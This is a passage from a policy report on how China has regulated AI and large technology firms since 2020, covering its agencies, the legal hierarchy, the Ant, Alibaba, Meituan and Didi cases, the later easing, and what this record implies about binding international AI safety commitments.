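# Chinese enforcement toward AI firms since 2020 and what it says about binding international safety commitments

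## Who regulates AI firms in China, and what counts as a binding commitment

Chinese companies that offer artificial intelligence to the public work under close state supervision. Between 2020 and 2022, the government investigated and fined the country's largest technology companies and halted some of their activities. It eased off from 2022, then began requiring companies to file public generative AI services (those that produce text, images, audio or video) with the state before launch. Meanwhile, governments began to discuss international limits on dangerous AI, which raised the question of whether China would accept binding limits. Its domestic record is hard to use as evidence, because giving orders to its own companies does not commit the government to anything internationally.

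### The bodies that give the orders

China has no single AI regulator. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*, a law firm's guide, lists six ministries and agencies that jointly develop the rules, but the list is incomplete.

The Chinese Communist Party stands above all the state bodies that regulate AI firms. Article 3 of the Cybersecurity Law places cybersecurity work under Party leadership, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University (*Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2026). The Party also takes part in drafting. NPC Observer, a website that tracks the Chinese legislature, lists the office of a Party commission on cyberspace as one of the law's two principal drafters (*Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*). A Party decision normally reaches a company through a state body, which then acts under its own legal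 powers.

The State Council is China's cabinet, headed by the premier. It issues national regulations and can change or annul ministry rules it finds inappropriate. When a matter falls to several ministries, they must either ask the State Council for a regulation or write a joint rule, according to the official English text in China Daily's *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023).

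The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, carries out most AI enforcement. It runs the filing system and can order a company to correct or suspend a service. It can also open a cybersecurity review, which examines whether a company's products or data handling endanger national security. WilmerHale's *China's CAC Promulgates Administrative Law Enforcement Procedures* (2023) lists the ride-hailing company Didi and the American chip maker Micron among the companies the CAC has reviewed. The CAC has largely the same staff and leadership as the Party office that helped draft the Cybersecurity Law.

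The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) enforces competition law. It can order a company to end a practice, block a merger, and impose fines that scale with annual sales. It also issues national standards, including some on AI. For example, CSET's translators list it as an author of the draft standard *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*.

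The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) promotes the AI industry and regulates parts of it. It licenses telecommunications businesses, and in April 2026 it and ten other departments issued trial measures on the ethical review of AI technology. The legislature voted to remove its minister, Li Lecheng, on 6 November 2026. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported the removal without giving a reason.

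TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, writes technical tests and safety guidance for AI. It cannot give orders to companies, but regulators with that power use its documents as a standard for assessing companies.

Local cyberspace offices do much of the daily enforcement. According to WilmerHale, any office at county level or above can penalise a violation that occurred in its area, so Beijing has many offices to carry out its instructions.

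Fines are often a smaller threat than suspension. *China* (Library of Congress, 2026) describes the higher penalties that took effect under the Cybersecurity Law in January 2026. An ordinary network operator whose neglect of its security duties has grave consequences, such as a large data leak, now faces a fine of at most 2 million yuan, about US$286,000. Competition and data-protection fines can be far higher, but DLA Piper also lists warnings, suspension of a service or business licence, blocking, and blacklisting. A week offline would hurt a company with millions of users much more than a 2 million yuan fine.

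### Which rules outrank which

The Legislation Law ranks the Constitution first, then laws, then State Council regulations, then the rules of individual departments. Technical standards and policy frameworks fall outside that ranking, and their legal force depends on whether a law, regulation or rule refers to them.

| Instrument | Who issues it | AI example | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 (in force 1 January 2026) | Binding; overrides everything below it |
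| Administrative regulation | State Council | Regulation on Network Data Security Management, Article 19 (in force 1 January 2025) | Binding; overrides departmental rules |
| Departmental rule | Ministries and agencies, alone or jointly | Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (in force 15 August 2023) | Binding, but must rest on a law or regulation |
| National standard | SAMR and the standardisation authorities | Labelling method for AI-generated content (in force 1 September 2025) | Binding if mandatory, advisory if recommended |
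| Framework or guideline | TC260, ministries | TC260's security guidelines for AI agents (July 2026) | Advisory |

The higher-ranking rules in this hierarchy require very little of AI companies. Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law commits the state to support research, build computing infrastructure, improve ethical norms and strengthen risk monitoring, but it places no duty on developers. According to Caixin Global's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First Ever AI Clause* (2025), the first draft of the amendment, in September 2025, had no AI content. The State Council's data regulation, one level below, has a single sentence on generative AI. It requires providers to strengthen the security management of their training data and, in Sabio's English version, *Regulation on Network Data Security Management* (2024), to "take effective measures" against data risks.

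AI firms' practical duties are set out in departmental rules. The CAC and six other regulators issued the Interim Measures on 10 July 2023, three months after the first draft (Library of Congress, *China*, 2023). The measures cover training data, illegal content, the treatment of users, and the security assessment and filing that many services must complete. Other departmental rules cover recommendation algorithms (since March 2022), synthetic media (since January 2023) and chatbots that simulate a human personality (since July 2026). No comprehensive AI law is in force, though Caixin reported in November 2026 that the government intends to speed up work on one (*中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法*).

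Government departments may not impose new obligations on companies without a basis in a higher-ranking legal text, so the Interim Measures open by naming the statutes they rest on. These include the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, as the translation in Digital Policy Alert's *China* shows. The heavier penalties come from those statutes. Departmental rules are also easy to change. A law normally goes through the legislature's committees, at least thirty days of public comment and a majority vote of the Standing Committee, while a departmental rule needs a decision at a ministerial meeting and the signature of the department's head.

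Advisory standards can carry considerable weight in practice. Under Article 24 of the Cybersecurity Law, network products and services must meet mandatory national standards, including the labelling standard in the table. The main safety standard for generative AI is only recommended, but it includes guidance on how to file with the authorities, so a company that wants its service approved has reason to treat it as compulsory. How strong that pressure is remains uncertain. In a note to CSET's translation of *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, the translators doubt that regulators can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese developers compete so hard and release new models so fast.

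### Campaigns and routine enforcement

A routine case starts when officials suspect a particular company of a violation. Under written procedures the CAC has had since 2023, officials open a case, investigate and collect evidence, review the file, reach a decision, notify the company and carry out the decision (China Justice Observer, *China Issues Procedural Rules for Cyber Law Enforcement*). The company has the right to a hearing and a defence.

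In a campaign, the central authority picks a problem, sets a period of weeks or months, tells local offices and platforms what to look for, and publishes totals at the end, such as the number of accounts closed and items removed. The CAC's Qinglang ("clear and bright") series is the best-known example on the Chinese internet. Formal penalties still need a legal basis and a procedure, but platforms close many of the accounts and remove much of the content themselves, on instruction, before anyone opens a case against them.

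An enforcement campaign can begin or end without new legislation because regulators have the powers all along. The number of officials using those powers changes, as do their targets. The rules are worded loosely enough to allow this. A duty to take "effective measures" can support a warning, a suspension or no action, depending on how closely the regulator chooses to look, and a regulator may penalize conduct in June and ignore it in October under the same text.

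The Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in 2017, is a rough check on this account. Its text did not change until January 2026, after both the crackdown on the big platforms and the easing that followed, so amendments to this law explain neither. Two other major data laws did take effect in 2021, in the middle of the crackdown. A burst of enforcement is therefore weak evidence that Beijing has adopted a lasting policy, and a quiet year is weak evidence that it has given up a power.

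### What a binding commitment is

A binding international commitment is an obligation that a state accepts under international law, usually in a treaty. Signing a treaty generally signals an intention to join. The obligation begins once the state has ratified the treaty, meaning it has formally consented through its domestic procedure, and the treaty has entered into force. After that, the state cannot use its own laws to excuse a breach. Beijing can rewrite a domestic departmental rule within a few months, but to change or end a treaty obligation it must persuade the other parties or withdraw on the treaty's terms.

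On 16 July 2026 China's foreign minister and representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement to create a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The Standing Committee voted to ratify it on 6 November. According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, the agreement takes effect after three ratifications, members must pay annual contributions, and a member that wants to leave must give at least a year's notice. These are legal obligations, but none of them stops anyone from training or releasing a dangerous model. A commitment can therefore be legally binding and still restrict very little, so both its legal force and what it restricts need checking.

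Three other kinds of promise often appear in the same news stories.

- A **declaration** is a political statement by governments. The Bletchley Declaration of 2023, on the risks of the most advanced AI, is one. A government that ignores it may pay in reputation, but it breaks no law.
- A **company pledge** comes from firms. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, class the company commitments from the Seoul summit process as voluntary. They also observe that voluntary guidance can be more detailed than legislation and still carry no penalty for a firm that ignores it.
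- A **dialogue** is a forum for talking. The United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first session in July 2026. In Magliveras's view, the UN processes now under way cannot lead to binding rules on AI.

Verification means that other parties can check whether a state is keeping its word without relying on that state's own account, usually through inspectors, monitoring instruments and mandatory disclosure. A treaty can be binding without it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans an entire class of weapon but has no inspection system, while the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 sends international inspectors into member states' chemical plants. China belongs to both. For AI, verification might mean letting outsiders confirm how much computing power was used to train a model, or whether a developer ran the required safety tests before release. When a Chinese company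 files a service with regulators, its own government examines the paperwork, but foreign governments gain no right to see it, so this domestic supervision gives them no assurance that China is keeping an international commitment.

### Capacity, priority and willingness to be bound

These distinctions raise three questions about any episode of Chinese enforcement. The first is capacity, or whether the state can make companies comply. This includes how fast they obey, how many escape enforcement, and whether they keep complying once officials stop checking. The second is priority, or which risks the state uses its power to address. A regulator that removes thousands of chatbots for political content has shown little about how it would treat a model that might help someone build a weapon. The third is willingness to be bound, or whether the state accepts limits that other states can check. Domestic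 enforcement is only weak evidence of this, and the strongest evidence is what a government ratifies and whom it lets in to inspect.

Nuclear testing shows that a government able to keep a promise may still decline to make it binding. The Chinese state owns its weapons laboratories and test sites, so Beijing can stop its own tests with a single order, and in July 1996 it announced that it was doing so. That September it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which provides for on-site inspections. Neither China nor the United States, which stopped testing in 1992, has ratified the treaty. Both governments can keep the promise not to test, but neither has made it in a form that would let foreign inspectors hold them to it.

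## The platform crackdown of 2020 to 2022

In May 2020 the Chinese government's annual work report promised a tolerant approach to internet platforms, the companies that run online marketplaces, payment apps and delivery services. Alibaba and Tencent had grown under that policy into two of China's most valuable companies. By the end of the year officials had stopped the world's largest share offering two days before trading and opened a case against Alibaba. They later fined Alibaba, the food-delivery company Meituan and the ride-hailing company Didi a total of almost 30 billion yuan.

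### Ant Group's halted listing, November 2020

Ant Group, an affiliate of Alibaba, ran the payment app Alipay and also arranged loans, insurance and investments. It planned to raise $35 billion by selling shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong, with trading to begin on 5 November 2020 (Fortune, 2020). Ant called itself a technology company, although almost 90 per cent of its revenue came from financial services, according to *Agility Over Stability*, a study by the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang (2022). The label was valuable because it kept Ant clear of much of the regulation that applies to banks, and because investors were paying about four times as much for a yuan of a technology company's profit as for a yuan of a bank's.

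According to Ant's filing, partner banks put up almost 98 per cent of the money it lent, so Ant earned fees on loans whose losses fell mostly on others. China's central bank would have to help rescue any bank that these loans brought down. It had been trying to change this arrangement since at least 2018, when it was drafting capital and risk rules for financial technology companies.

On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma, who co-founded Alibaba and controlled Ant, accused the state banks of a pawnshop mentality in a speech at a financial conference in Shanghai. He also called the Basel Accords, the international standards for bank capital, a club for the elderly. A newspaper affiliated with the central bank published three days of rebuttals. On 31 October a State Council committee under Vice Premier Liu He decided that regulators should treat similar financial activities alike, whatever kind of company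 carried them out. On 2 November the central bank and three other regulators summoned Ma and published draft rules on online lending.

Under the draft, a lender like Ant would have to fund at least 30 per cent of any loan it made jointly with a bank. Ant had been funding about 2 per cent, so the same amount of its own money would support about a fifteenth as much joint lending. Investors had priced the shares on the basis of the lower figure.

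The Shanghai exchange suspended Ant Group's listing on 3 November 2020. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020) cited Article 26 of the registration rules for its technology board and Article 60 of its own review rules. The exchange said that because of the summons and the change in regulation, Ant "may no longer meet the conditions" for listing, but it did not accuse Ant of any offence. Two days later Ant and its underwriters called off the Shanghai offering and arranged refunds. The Shanghai Stock Exchange (2021) described this as their own decision.

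Ant's immediate penalty was the loss of its offering, and it paid no fine until 2023. In December 2020 financial regulators told Ant to separate payments from lending, meet strict capital requirements and reorganise as a financial holding company. Ant seemed slow to comply, according to Zhang, so in April 2021 regulators summoned it again, along with twelve other companies, and made more specific demands.

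### The fine on Alibaba, April 2021

On 24 December 2020 SAMR, the competition regulator, announced in one sentence on its website that it was investigating Alibaba. According to Zhang, interviewed in *How China Regulates Tech* (Hendrix, 2024), Alibaba's shares fell more than 13 per cent the next trading day, reducing its market value by over $100 billion.

The investigation concerned a practice known in Chinese as "choose one from two". From 2015 Alibaba banned merchants on its marketplaces from opening shops on rival platforms or joining their promotions, and it used its data and algorithms to detect and punish those who did. JD.com, a rival retailer, complained about this in 2015.

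To prove an abuse of dominance, a competition regulator first has to define the market. Alibaba argued that the market covered only sales by businesses to consumers. SAMR spent sixteen paragraphs rejecting this and counted sales between individuals too, according to *Beijing's anti-monopoly findings on Alibaba*, which translates much of the decision in the newsletter Pekingnology. On SAMR's definition, Alibaba took 71 per cent of the ten main platforms' service revenue in 2019 and handled 62 per cent of the value of goods sold online. Its share of revenue had been 86 per cent in 2015, so its dominance was already shrinking when SAMR acted.

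SAMR relied on Article 17 of the Anti-Monopoly Law, which forbids a dominant company to restrict its trading partners to itself without good reason. For the fine it relied on Articles 47 and 49, as a summary on the legal news site Mondaq records. The law allowed a fine of between 1 and 10 per cent of annual sales, and SAMR chose 4 per cent. The base was Alibaba's 2019 sales in China, 455.712 billion yuan:

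455.712 billion × 0.04 = 18.228 billion yuan, or about US$2.8 billion.

The minimum would have been about 4.6 billion yuan and the maximum about 45.6 billion. SAMR used the sales of 2019, apparently because it counted back from the year in which it opened the case. Even well below the maximum, the fine broke the Chinese antitrust record, which the American chip company Qualcomm had held since 2015, according to the South China Morning Post's *Alibaba antitrust investigation*. (Alibaba owned the newspaper.)

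SAMR completed the Alibaba case in under four months, though cases of this kind can last years, and issued its decision four days after sending the company its objections, according to the Wolters Kluwer competition-law blog post *China's antitrust penalty for Alibaba*. Alibaba waived its right to a hearing and publicly thanked the regulator.

SAMR also sent Alibaba a guidance letter with sixteen demands. Some, such as neutral search algorithms, protection of personal information and better complaint handling, had little to do with exclusive contracts. Alibaba had to send SAMR a compliance report every year for three years. The letter was not legally binding, and Zhang doubts that the competition law gave SAMR a clear basis for asking so much. Alibaba still promised to spend billions on lowering merchants' costs.

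Investors welcomed the fine. Alibaba's shares rose sharply on the next trading day, after the company said that the penalty closed the investigation (the Financial Times' *Alibaba shares soar after record antitrust fine*). Its executives expected no material effect on the business. The December announcement carried no legal penalty, but it had cost shareholders more than thirty-five times the amount of the fine.

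### The fine on Meituan, October 2021

SAMR opened its case against Meituan in April 2021, the month it fined Alibaba, under the same article of the same law. According to 国家反垄断局's *中国反垄断执法年度报告（2021）* (2022), the annual report of SAMR's antitrust bureau, Meituan had pushed restaurants into exclusive contracts since 2018. It charged higher rates to restaurants that refused and delayed putting them on the app. Restaurants that signed had to pay deposits, which gave them a reason to stay.

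On 8 October SAMR fined Meituan 3.442 billion yuan, or 3 per cent of its 2020 sales in China, and ordered it to return 1.289 billion yuan in deposits to restaurants. As with Alibaba, SAMR also issued a guidance letter and required three years of compliance reports.

Caixin Global (2021) called Meituan's fine relatively lenient, given the 10 per cent maximum. *China fines Meituan $533m for monopolist practices* (2021), in the Party-owned Global Times, attributed the milder rate to differences in how Meituan and Alibaba had corrected their conduct. Alibaba's offence also went back three years further, which may have contributed to the difference. Meituan accepted the penalty within hours, and its shares, like Alibaba's, jumped once the case was over (Yicai Global, *Meituan’s Shares Surge as China Antitrust Probe Ends With USD528 Million Fine*).

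### The review of Didi, July 2021 to July 2022

Didi listed on the New York Stock Exchange on 30 June 2021. Two days later the CAC, the internet regulator, announced a cybersecurity review of the company and soon ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. According to press reports that Zhang cites, the CAC had urged Didi to examine its data security thoroughly before listing abroad, but Didi went ahead.

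The legal basis was weak at first because the review rules then in force dealt mainly with purchases of network equipment and services by operators of critical infrastructure and did not mention foreign listings. Within days the CAC proposed rules requiring companies that held large amounts of personal data to pass a review before listing abroad. Regulators later used security reviews against AI companies too.

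A year later, on 21 July 2022, the CAC fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) and fined its chief executive, Cheng Wei, and president, Jean Liu, 1 million yuan each. The CAC said Didi had illegally handled 64.7 billion pieces of personal information since 2015, according to the statement translated in *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case, Describe ‘Despicable’ Data Abuses* (Webster, 2022). About 83 per cent of these concerned passengers' travel intentions, which Didi had analysed without clearly telling them. Smaller items were more sensitive, including 107 million pieces of facial recognition data and 57.8 million drivers' identity numbers stored without encryption.

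The CAC said that Didi's data handling had seriously affected national security and that the company had pretended to comply while evading supervision. It withheld the details on national security grounds, so outsiders cannot judge whether Didi endangered the state or mainly embarrassed a regulator.

The fine exceeded 4 per cent of Didi's annual revenue, close to the 5 per cent maximum in the Personal Information Protection Law, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *Cyberspace Administration of China Issues Statement on Didi’s $1.2B Fines* (2022). That law took effect in November 2021, four months after the review began. The older Cybersecurity Law capped fines for misusing personal data at ten times the illegal income, or at 1 million yuan where the regulator found none. The CAC did not publish how it calculated the fine, but it said Didi's violations had continued after the new law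 took effect, which probably allowed it to impose such a large fine.

Didi suffered most of the four companies. The security problems blocked a planned move to the Hong Kong exchange, and its shares fell 44 per cent. In May 2022 more than 90 per cent of voting shareholders backed leaving New York, according to China Briefing's *How Did Didi Run Afoul of China’s Cybersecurity Regulators?*

### Scale and speed

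The four actions were the largest part of a wider campaign. The National Anti-Monopoly Bureau counted 175 antitrust cases in 2021, up 61.5 per cent on the year before, with 23.6 billion yuan in fines and confiscated income. Alibaba and Meituan paid about 92 per cent of that. SAMR also penalised platform companies for 98 past deals they had failed to declare, although the law then limited each fine to 500,000 yuan. It blocked a merger between two game-streaming companies, Huya and Douyu, and made Tencent give up exclusive music rights.

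The fastest crackdown was on private tutoring, outside the platform sector. On 24 July 2021 the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council jointly ordered an end to for-profit tutoring in school subjects for children in compulsory education. Existing companies had to become non-profit organisations, and could no longer raise money on the stock market or teach those subjects at weekends or in school holidays. TAL Education, New Oriental and Gaotu, all listed in New York, had each lost more than half their value in a single day as word of the order spread. The order was meant to reduce homework for pupils and fees for parents, and it destroyed most of the industry's value without new legislation.

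Altogether the crackdown cost Chinese technology companies more than $1 trillion in market value, according to an interview with Zhang in The Strategist, *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*. The fines on Alibaba, Meituan and Didi came to about $4.5 billion, less than half of one per cent of that loss. American threats to delist Chinese companies, rising interest rates and China's pandemic lockdowns also contributed to the fall in prices, but the 13 per cent drop on the day after SAMR's one-sentence notice was clearly a reaction to the notice.

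### Competing explanations

One explanation accepts the official reasons. The platforms had trapped merchants in exclusive contracts, blocked links to one another's services and treated delivery workers badly. Competition authorities in the United States and Europe were pursuing similar complaints against their own technology companies. This explanation fits Alibaba and Meituan well, but it doesn't explain why SAMR took no action on JD.com's complaint for five years, or why it acted when Alibaba's market share had already fallen. It also explains little about Ant or Didi. The campaign also did little for competition. Zhang sees few good results from it and thinks the big companies' positions are now very hard to shift.

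Financial risk best explains the action against Ant. Online lending between individuals had ended in mass fraud and protest a few years earlier, and the state had also dealt with the collapse of large private groups such as the insurer Anbang. Ant, valued at around $320 billion, more than JPMorgan Chase, was arranging loans on which it would bear few losses. Zhang told Hendrix that the financial regulators wanted to stop the listing out of genuine concern. Data security is likewise the best explanation for the Didi case, but the public cannot inspect the CAC's national security findings as it can Ant's lending model.

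The political explanation is that Beijing wanted to show wealthy business owners that it was in charge. Officials stopped Ant's listing ten days after Ma insulted them in public, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Xi Jinping personally made the decision. Ma then dropped out of sight for months, according to *China’s Jumpy Take on Tech* (2022) in the University of Hong Kong's magazine, HKU Bulletin. In December 2020 the Politburo, the Party's top policy body, called for stronger antitrust regulation and an end to the excessive expansion of capital. Rich founders started giving money away. Meituan's chief executive promised $2.27 billion in shares to charity, and Tencent pledged about $7.7 billion for social and environmental projects.

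A more dramatic account explains the campaign as a fight between factions. The Wall Street Journal also reported that officials had looked into who stood to profit from Ant's listing. The China Story's *The Dreary and the Dramatic* is sceptical of explanations like this, in which the private interests of Party leaders and their hangers-on drive policy. Outsiders can rarely confirm such accounts or rule them out.

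The evidence favours a mixture of regulatory and political motives. The central bank's 2018 drafts show that the case against Ant predated Ma's speech, so the speech explains the timing of the halt to Ant's listing better than the cause. Financial regulators had no interest in restaurant contracts, nor SAMR in foreign listings, so it took a decision by the top leadership to turn the agencies' separate grievances into one campaign. The Politburo's phrase about capital suggests that the leaders' own concern was the companies' power. The moderate antitrust fines count against the strongest political reading, because a government set on breaking Alibaba could have fined it two and a half times as much.

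### The dynamic pyramid

Zhang's *High Wire* (2024) offers a theory of how such campaigns start and why they go too far. The three parts of this theory, the dynamic pyramid, are hierarchy, volatility and fragility.

The hierarchy has four levels: the top leaders, the regulators, the companies and the public. Officials' careers depend on the people above them. While the leaders are promoting an industry, an agency takes a risk if it attacks the industry's top companies, so it does little and reports few problems to its superiors. Censorship limits the public's complaints, and companies lobby to keep things that way. The problems grow until a crisis gets the leaders' attention, and they then signal that they want action.

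At that point the incentives reverse and enforcement becomes volatile. Every agency wants to prove its loyalty and expand its authority, and the courts rarely intervene. Regulators therefore "either do very little or do too much", as Zhang told Hendrix. The outcome is fragile because heavy-handed action frightens investors and does damage that the leaders also learn about late, after which they ease enforcement again.

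If the model is right, each case should show regulators leaving a known problem alone, acting quickly after a signal from the top, and then going too far.

| Target | Conduct or official concern dates from | Regulator acted | Fine, against the legal maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2018 | November 2020 | None until 2023 |
| Alibaba | 2015 | December 2020 | 4% of sales, maximum 10% |
| Meituan | 2018 | April 2021 | 3% of sales, maximum 10% |
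| Didi | 2015 | July 2021 | Over 4% of revenue, maximum 5% |

The Alibaba case closely fits the first two predictions. SAMR took no public action on the 2015 complaint, the Politburo made its statement on 11 December 2020, and SAMR opened the case thirteen days later. Meituan's case came during the same wave of enforcement.

Ant's case fits less well. The central bank had been pushing for stricter rules for two years, while the securities regulator, which wanted Ant to list on Shanghai's new technology board, hurried the application through. The leadership settled this disagreement between the agencies. The Politburo's statement also came more than five weeks after the exchange halted the listing, so the signal must have been Liu He's committee meeting of 31 October or something that happened in private.

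The CAC had warned Didi before the company listed, so the regulator was not simply waiting for orders. Zhang reads the public announcement of the review as retaliation for ignoring that advice, which a regulator might do under almost any political system. The measures that followed are the best example of excess in the group: the removal of the app, a blocked listing and a fine near the maximum under a law passed after the investigation began.

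The model is worse at explaining the size of the penalties. Agencies competing to look tough should have pushed fines up as the campaign went on, but SAMR charged Meituan a lower rate than Alibaba. In 2026 SAMR fined the travel company Trip.com 7.5 per cent of its domestic sales, which the law firm Slaughter and May calls the highest rate so far in a Chinese platform dominance case. Alibaba's fine is still the largest in yuan. In 2021 SAMR's excess was in its informal demands. After the Alibaba decision, it and other agencies summoned 34 technology companies and gave them a month to correct their conduct. JD.com's public promise covered consumer protection, advertising and pricing as well as competition, all fields that SAMR supervises.

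The model also has no independent measure of a signal or of "too much". Observers usually identify the signal after the agencies have acted, which makes the theory hard to refute. It is still a useful guide to timing. Applied to AI, it implies that regulators may know about a danger for years and do nothing, and that their inaction would be little evidence of what they could do within weeks of an instruction from the top leadership.

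### What follows for limits on AI

The crackdown leaves little doubt that the Chinese government can enforce rules against large companies. Officials stopped a $35 billion offering two days before the shares were due to list, and they made some of China's most powerful companies rewrite contracts and refund deposits. None of the four companies challenged the government in court.

The record on lasting compliance is more mixed. Didi ignored the CAC's advice when it was not binding. SAMR reported that exclusive contracts had largely ended on platforms by the end of 2021, and it was still supervising Alibaba and Meituan the following year, according to 国家反垄断局's *中国反垄断执法年度报告 (2022)*. Yet the fines on Alibaba and Meituan did not deter every platform. The Trip.com case of 2026 also involved a platform that forbade its partners, in this case hotels, to list with competitors.

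These offences were also easy to find. Merchants knew about the exclusive contracts because they had signed them, and share offerings are public. A dangerous experiment inside an AI laboratory would have no comparable outside party to report it. The crackdown mostly tested whether regulators could order companies to stop a practice, rather than whether they could discover it.

The government was responding to financial instability, unfair trading, the handling of personal data, the cost of schooling and the independence of private capital, not to AI safety. Algorithms came up as tools of market power because Alibaba used them to police its merchants, and rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. The campaign was nearly over when ChatGPT appeared that November, so officials had not yet had to decide how dangerous they considered powerful general-purpose models.

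The antitrust and tutoring cases provide no evidence about Beijing's willingness to be bound, because no other government was a party to them. The Didi case does relate to foreign inspection. American regulators were demanding the audit papers of Chinese companies listed in New York, and Beijing responded by tightening its control over data leaving the country. In August 2022, a month after the fine on Didi, it signed an agreement that let American inspectors examine such papers in Hong Kong. Beijing accepted these outside checks when the alternative was the removal of Chinese companies from American exchanges.

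## The easing of 2022 to 2025

The Chinese government began to relax its pressure on technology companies in April 2022, while the CAC was still reviewing Didi. For the next three years it signaled the change mainly through meetings, interviews and official statements, and the legislature did not pass a law supporting private business until 2025. The easing also reached AI. In April 2023 the CAC proposed strict rules for generative AI services, and three months later it and six other agencies issued a much milder version.

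### How Beijing signalled the change

On 29 April 2022 the Politburo promised to finish the crackdown on the platform economy, officially called "rectification", and then to supervise platforms routinely and support their growth. The official summary made these promises in one sentence, as the translation in CSIS's *中共中央政治局召开会议 (2022年4月)* (2022) shows. On the news, Alibaba's shares closed 15.7 per cent higher in Hong Kong that day and Tencent's 11.1 per cent higher, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba, Tencent, Other Chinese Internet Giants Soar*. SAMR's one-sentence notice of December 2020 had lowered Alibaba's price by a similar amount.

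The Politburo gave no timetable, and official signals over the next few weeks were mixed. On 7 May regulators banned minors from sending virtual gifts on livestreaming platforms. The Berlin research institute MERICS took this to mean, in *Digital industry + Hong Kong's new Chief Executive + Economic downward spiral*, that the old laissez-faire would not return. Ten days later Vice Premier Liu He, whose committee had met just before the halt to Ant's listing, spoke in favour of platform companies and of technology listings at home and abroad. DigiChina, Stanford University's translation project, published the report of the speech as *Liu He* (2022). The CAC still fined Didi 8 billion yuan that July.

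In January 2023 Guo Shuqing, the central bank's Party secretary and a senior banking regulator, told Xinhua that the clean-up of 14 platform companies' financial businesses was "basically completed", with a few issues left. Ant announced the same day that no shareholder, alone or with others, would control the company, which ended Jack Ma's control, according to China Daily (2023). Didi began accepting new users again at about the same time.

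Ant's own case ended on 7 July 2023, when financial regulators fined the company and its affiliates 7.123 billion yuan (US$984 million), including confiscated income. The offences concerned corporate governance, consumer rights and business conduct (Fan, 2023, *Regulators fine Ant Group 7.12b yuan for violations*). The fine was about 0.3 per cent of Ant's 2020 valuation, so it cost shareholders far less than the lost listing and the restructuring. Regulators fined Tencent's payment company, Tenpay, on the same day. The securities regulator said work had moved from "centralised rectification" to "normalised supervision", according to Hong Kong Free Press (2023). The Politburo had used the same Chinese term for "normalised supervision" 14 months earlier.

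Five days after the fine, Premier Li Qiang publicly encouraged the platform companies, and the state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), endorsed some of their projects. The CAC published the final AI rules the next day, as Pekingnology noted.

Xi Jinping gave the most prominent signal of easing on 17 February 2025, when he met private entrepreneurs in Beijing, a few weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek released an AI model that competed with the best American ones. It was his first such meeting since November 2018, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Xi's Messages From Private Enterprise Symposium* (2025). Jack Ma attended, and a Bloomberg report in Fortune, *Xi hosts summit with Jack Ma, Chinese private sector leaders* (2025), treated the meeting as a show of support after years of turmoil.

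The Standing Committee adopted the Private Economy Promotion Law on 30 April 2025, and it took effect on 20 May. Its 78 articles cover fair competition, access to finance, technological innovation and the protection of companies' rights, according to Xinhua's *China adopts law dedicated to promoting private sector* (2025). The NDRC was one of its main drafters. A commentary featured on NPC Observer's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Promoting the Private Economy* (2025) objects that the law provides no concrete means of holding the government to its obligations. Caixin's opinion article *New Law Lays New Foundation for China's Private Sector* (2025) also sees difficulty in putting the law into practice. Local governments have begun to add detail, and Shanghai Municipality (2026) has issued its own regulations under the law. Still, the law gives companies little recourse if an agency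 starts another campaign.

### What officials relaxed and what they kept

The campaign ended. Financial regulators and the CAC closed their big cases, and leaders told companies to expect routine supervision instead of sudden summonses. Leaders also began to encourage the stock market listings they had recently obstructed, and the audit agreement of August 2022 made listings in New York safer.

Regulators kept almost all their legal powers, and some of those powers grew. Eight weeks after the Politburo's promise, the legislature amended the Anti-Monopoly Law to raise the maximum fine for failing to declare a merger from 500,000 yuan to 5 million, or to 10 per cent of annual sales if the deal harmed competition. The Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law remained in force, as did the CAC's rule on reviews before foreign listings, which took effect in February 2022 and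 covers companies holding the personal data of more than a million users. Despite Liu He's support for foreign listings, these companies still needed the CAC's approval to list abroad.

The state also gained influence inside some companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, says state bodies acquired board seats as part of the crackdown. Unlike a fine, a board seat keeps the state informed of a company's plans for as long as it holds the seat. The lasting effect is hard to measure because outsiders know little about how these directors use their position.

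Officials also maintained their control over what chatbots tell the public. By February 2023 they had told Tencent and Ant not to offer access to ChatGPT, and that summer Apple removed more than a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store on official orders. *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2024) describes both episodes. The app removals coincided with the CAC's largest concessions to Chinese AI developers.

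### From the April draft to the Interim Measures

The CAC published its draft on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. The table compares four points in the draft, as translated in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), with the final text in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

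| Point | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Output must be "true and accurate"; providers must be able to ensure that training data are true, accurate, objective and diverse (Articles 4 and 7) | Providers must take effective measures to improve the accuracy of output and the quality of training data (Articles 4 and 7) |
| Retraining after a violation | Providers must filter the content and, within three months, retrain the model or otherwise stop it recurring (Article 15) | Providers must promptly stop and remove illegal content, correct the problem by means such as retraining, and report it; no deadline (Article 14) |
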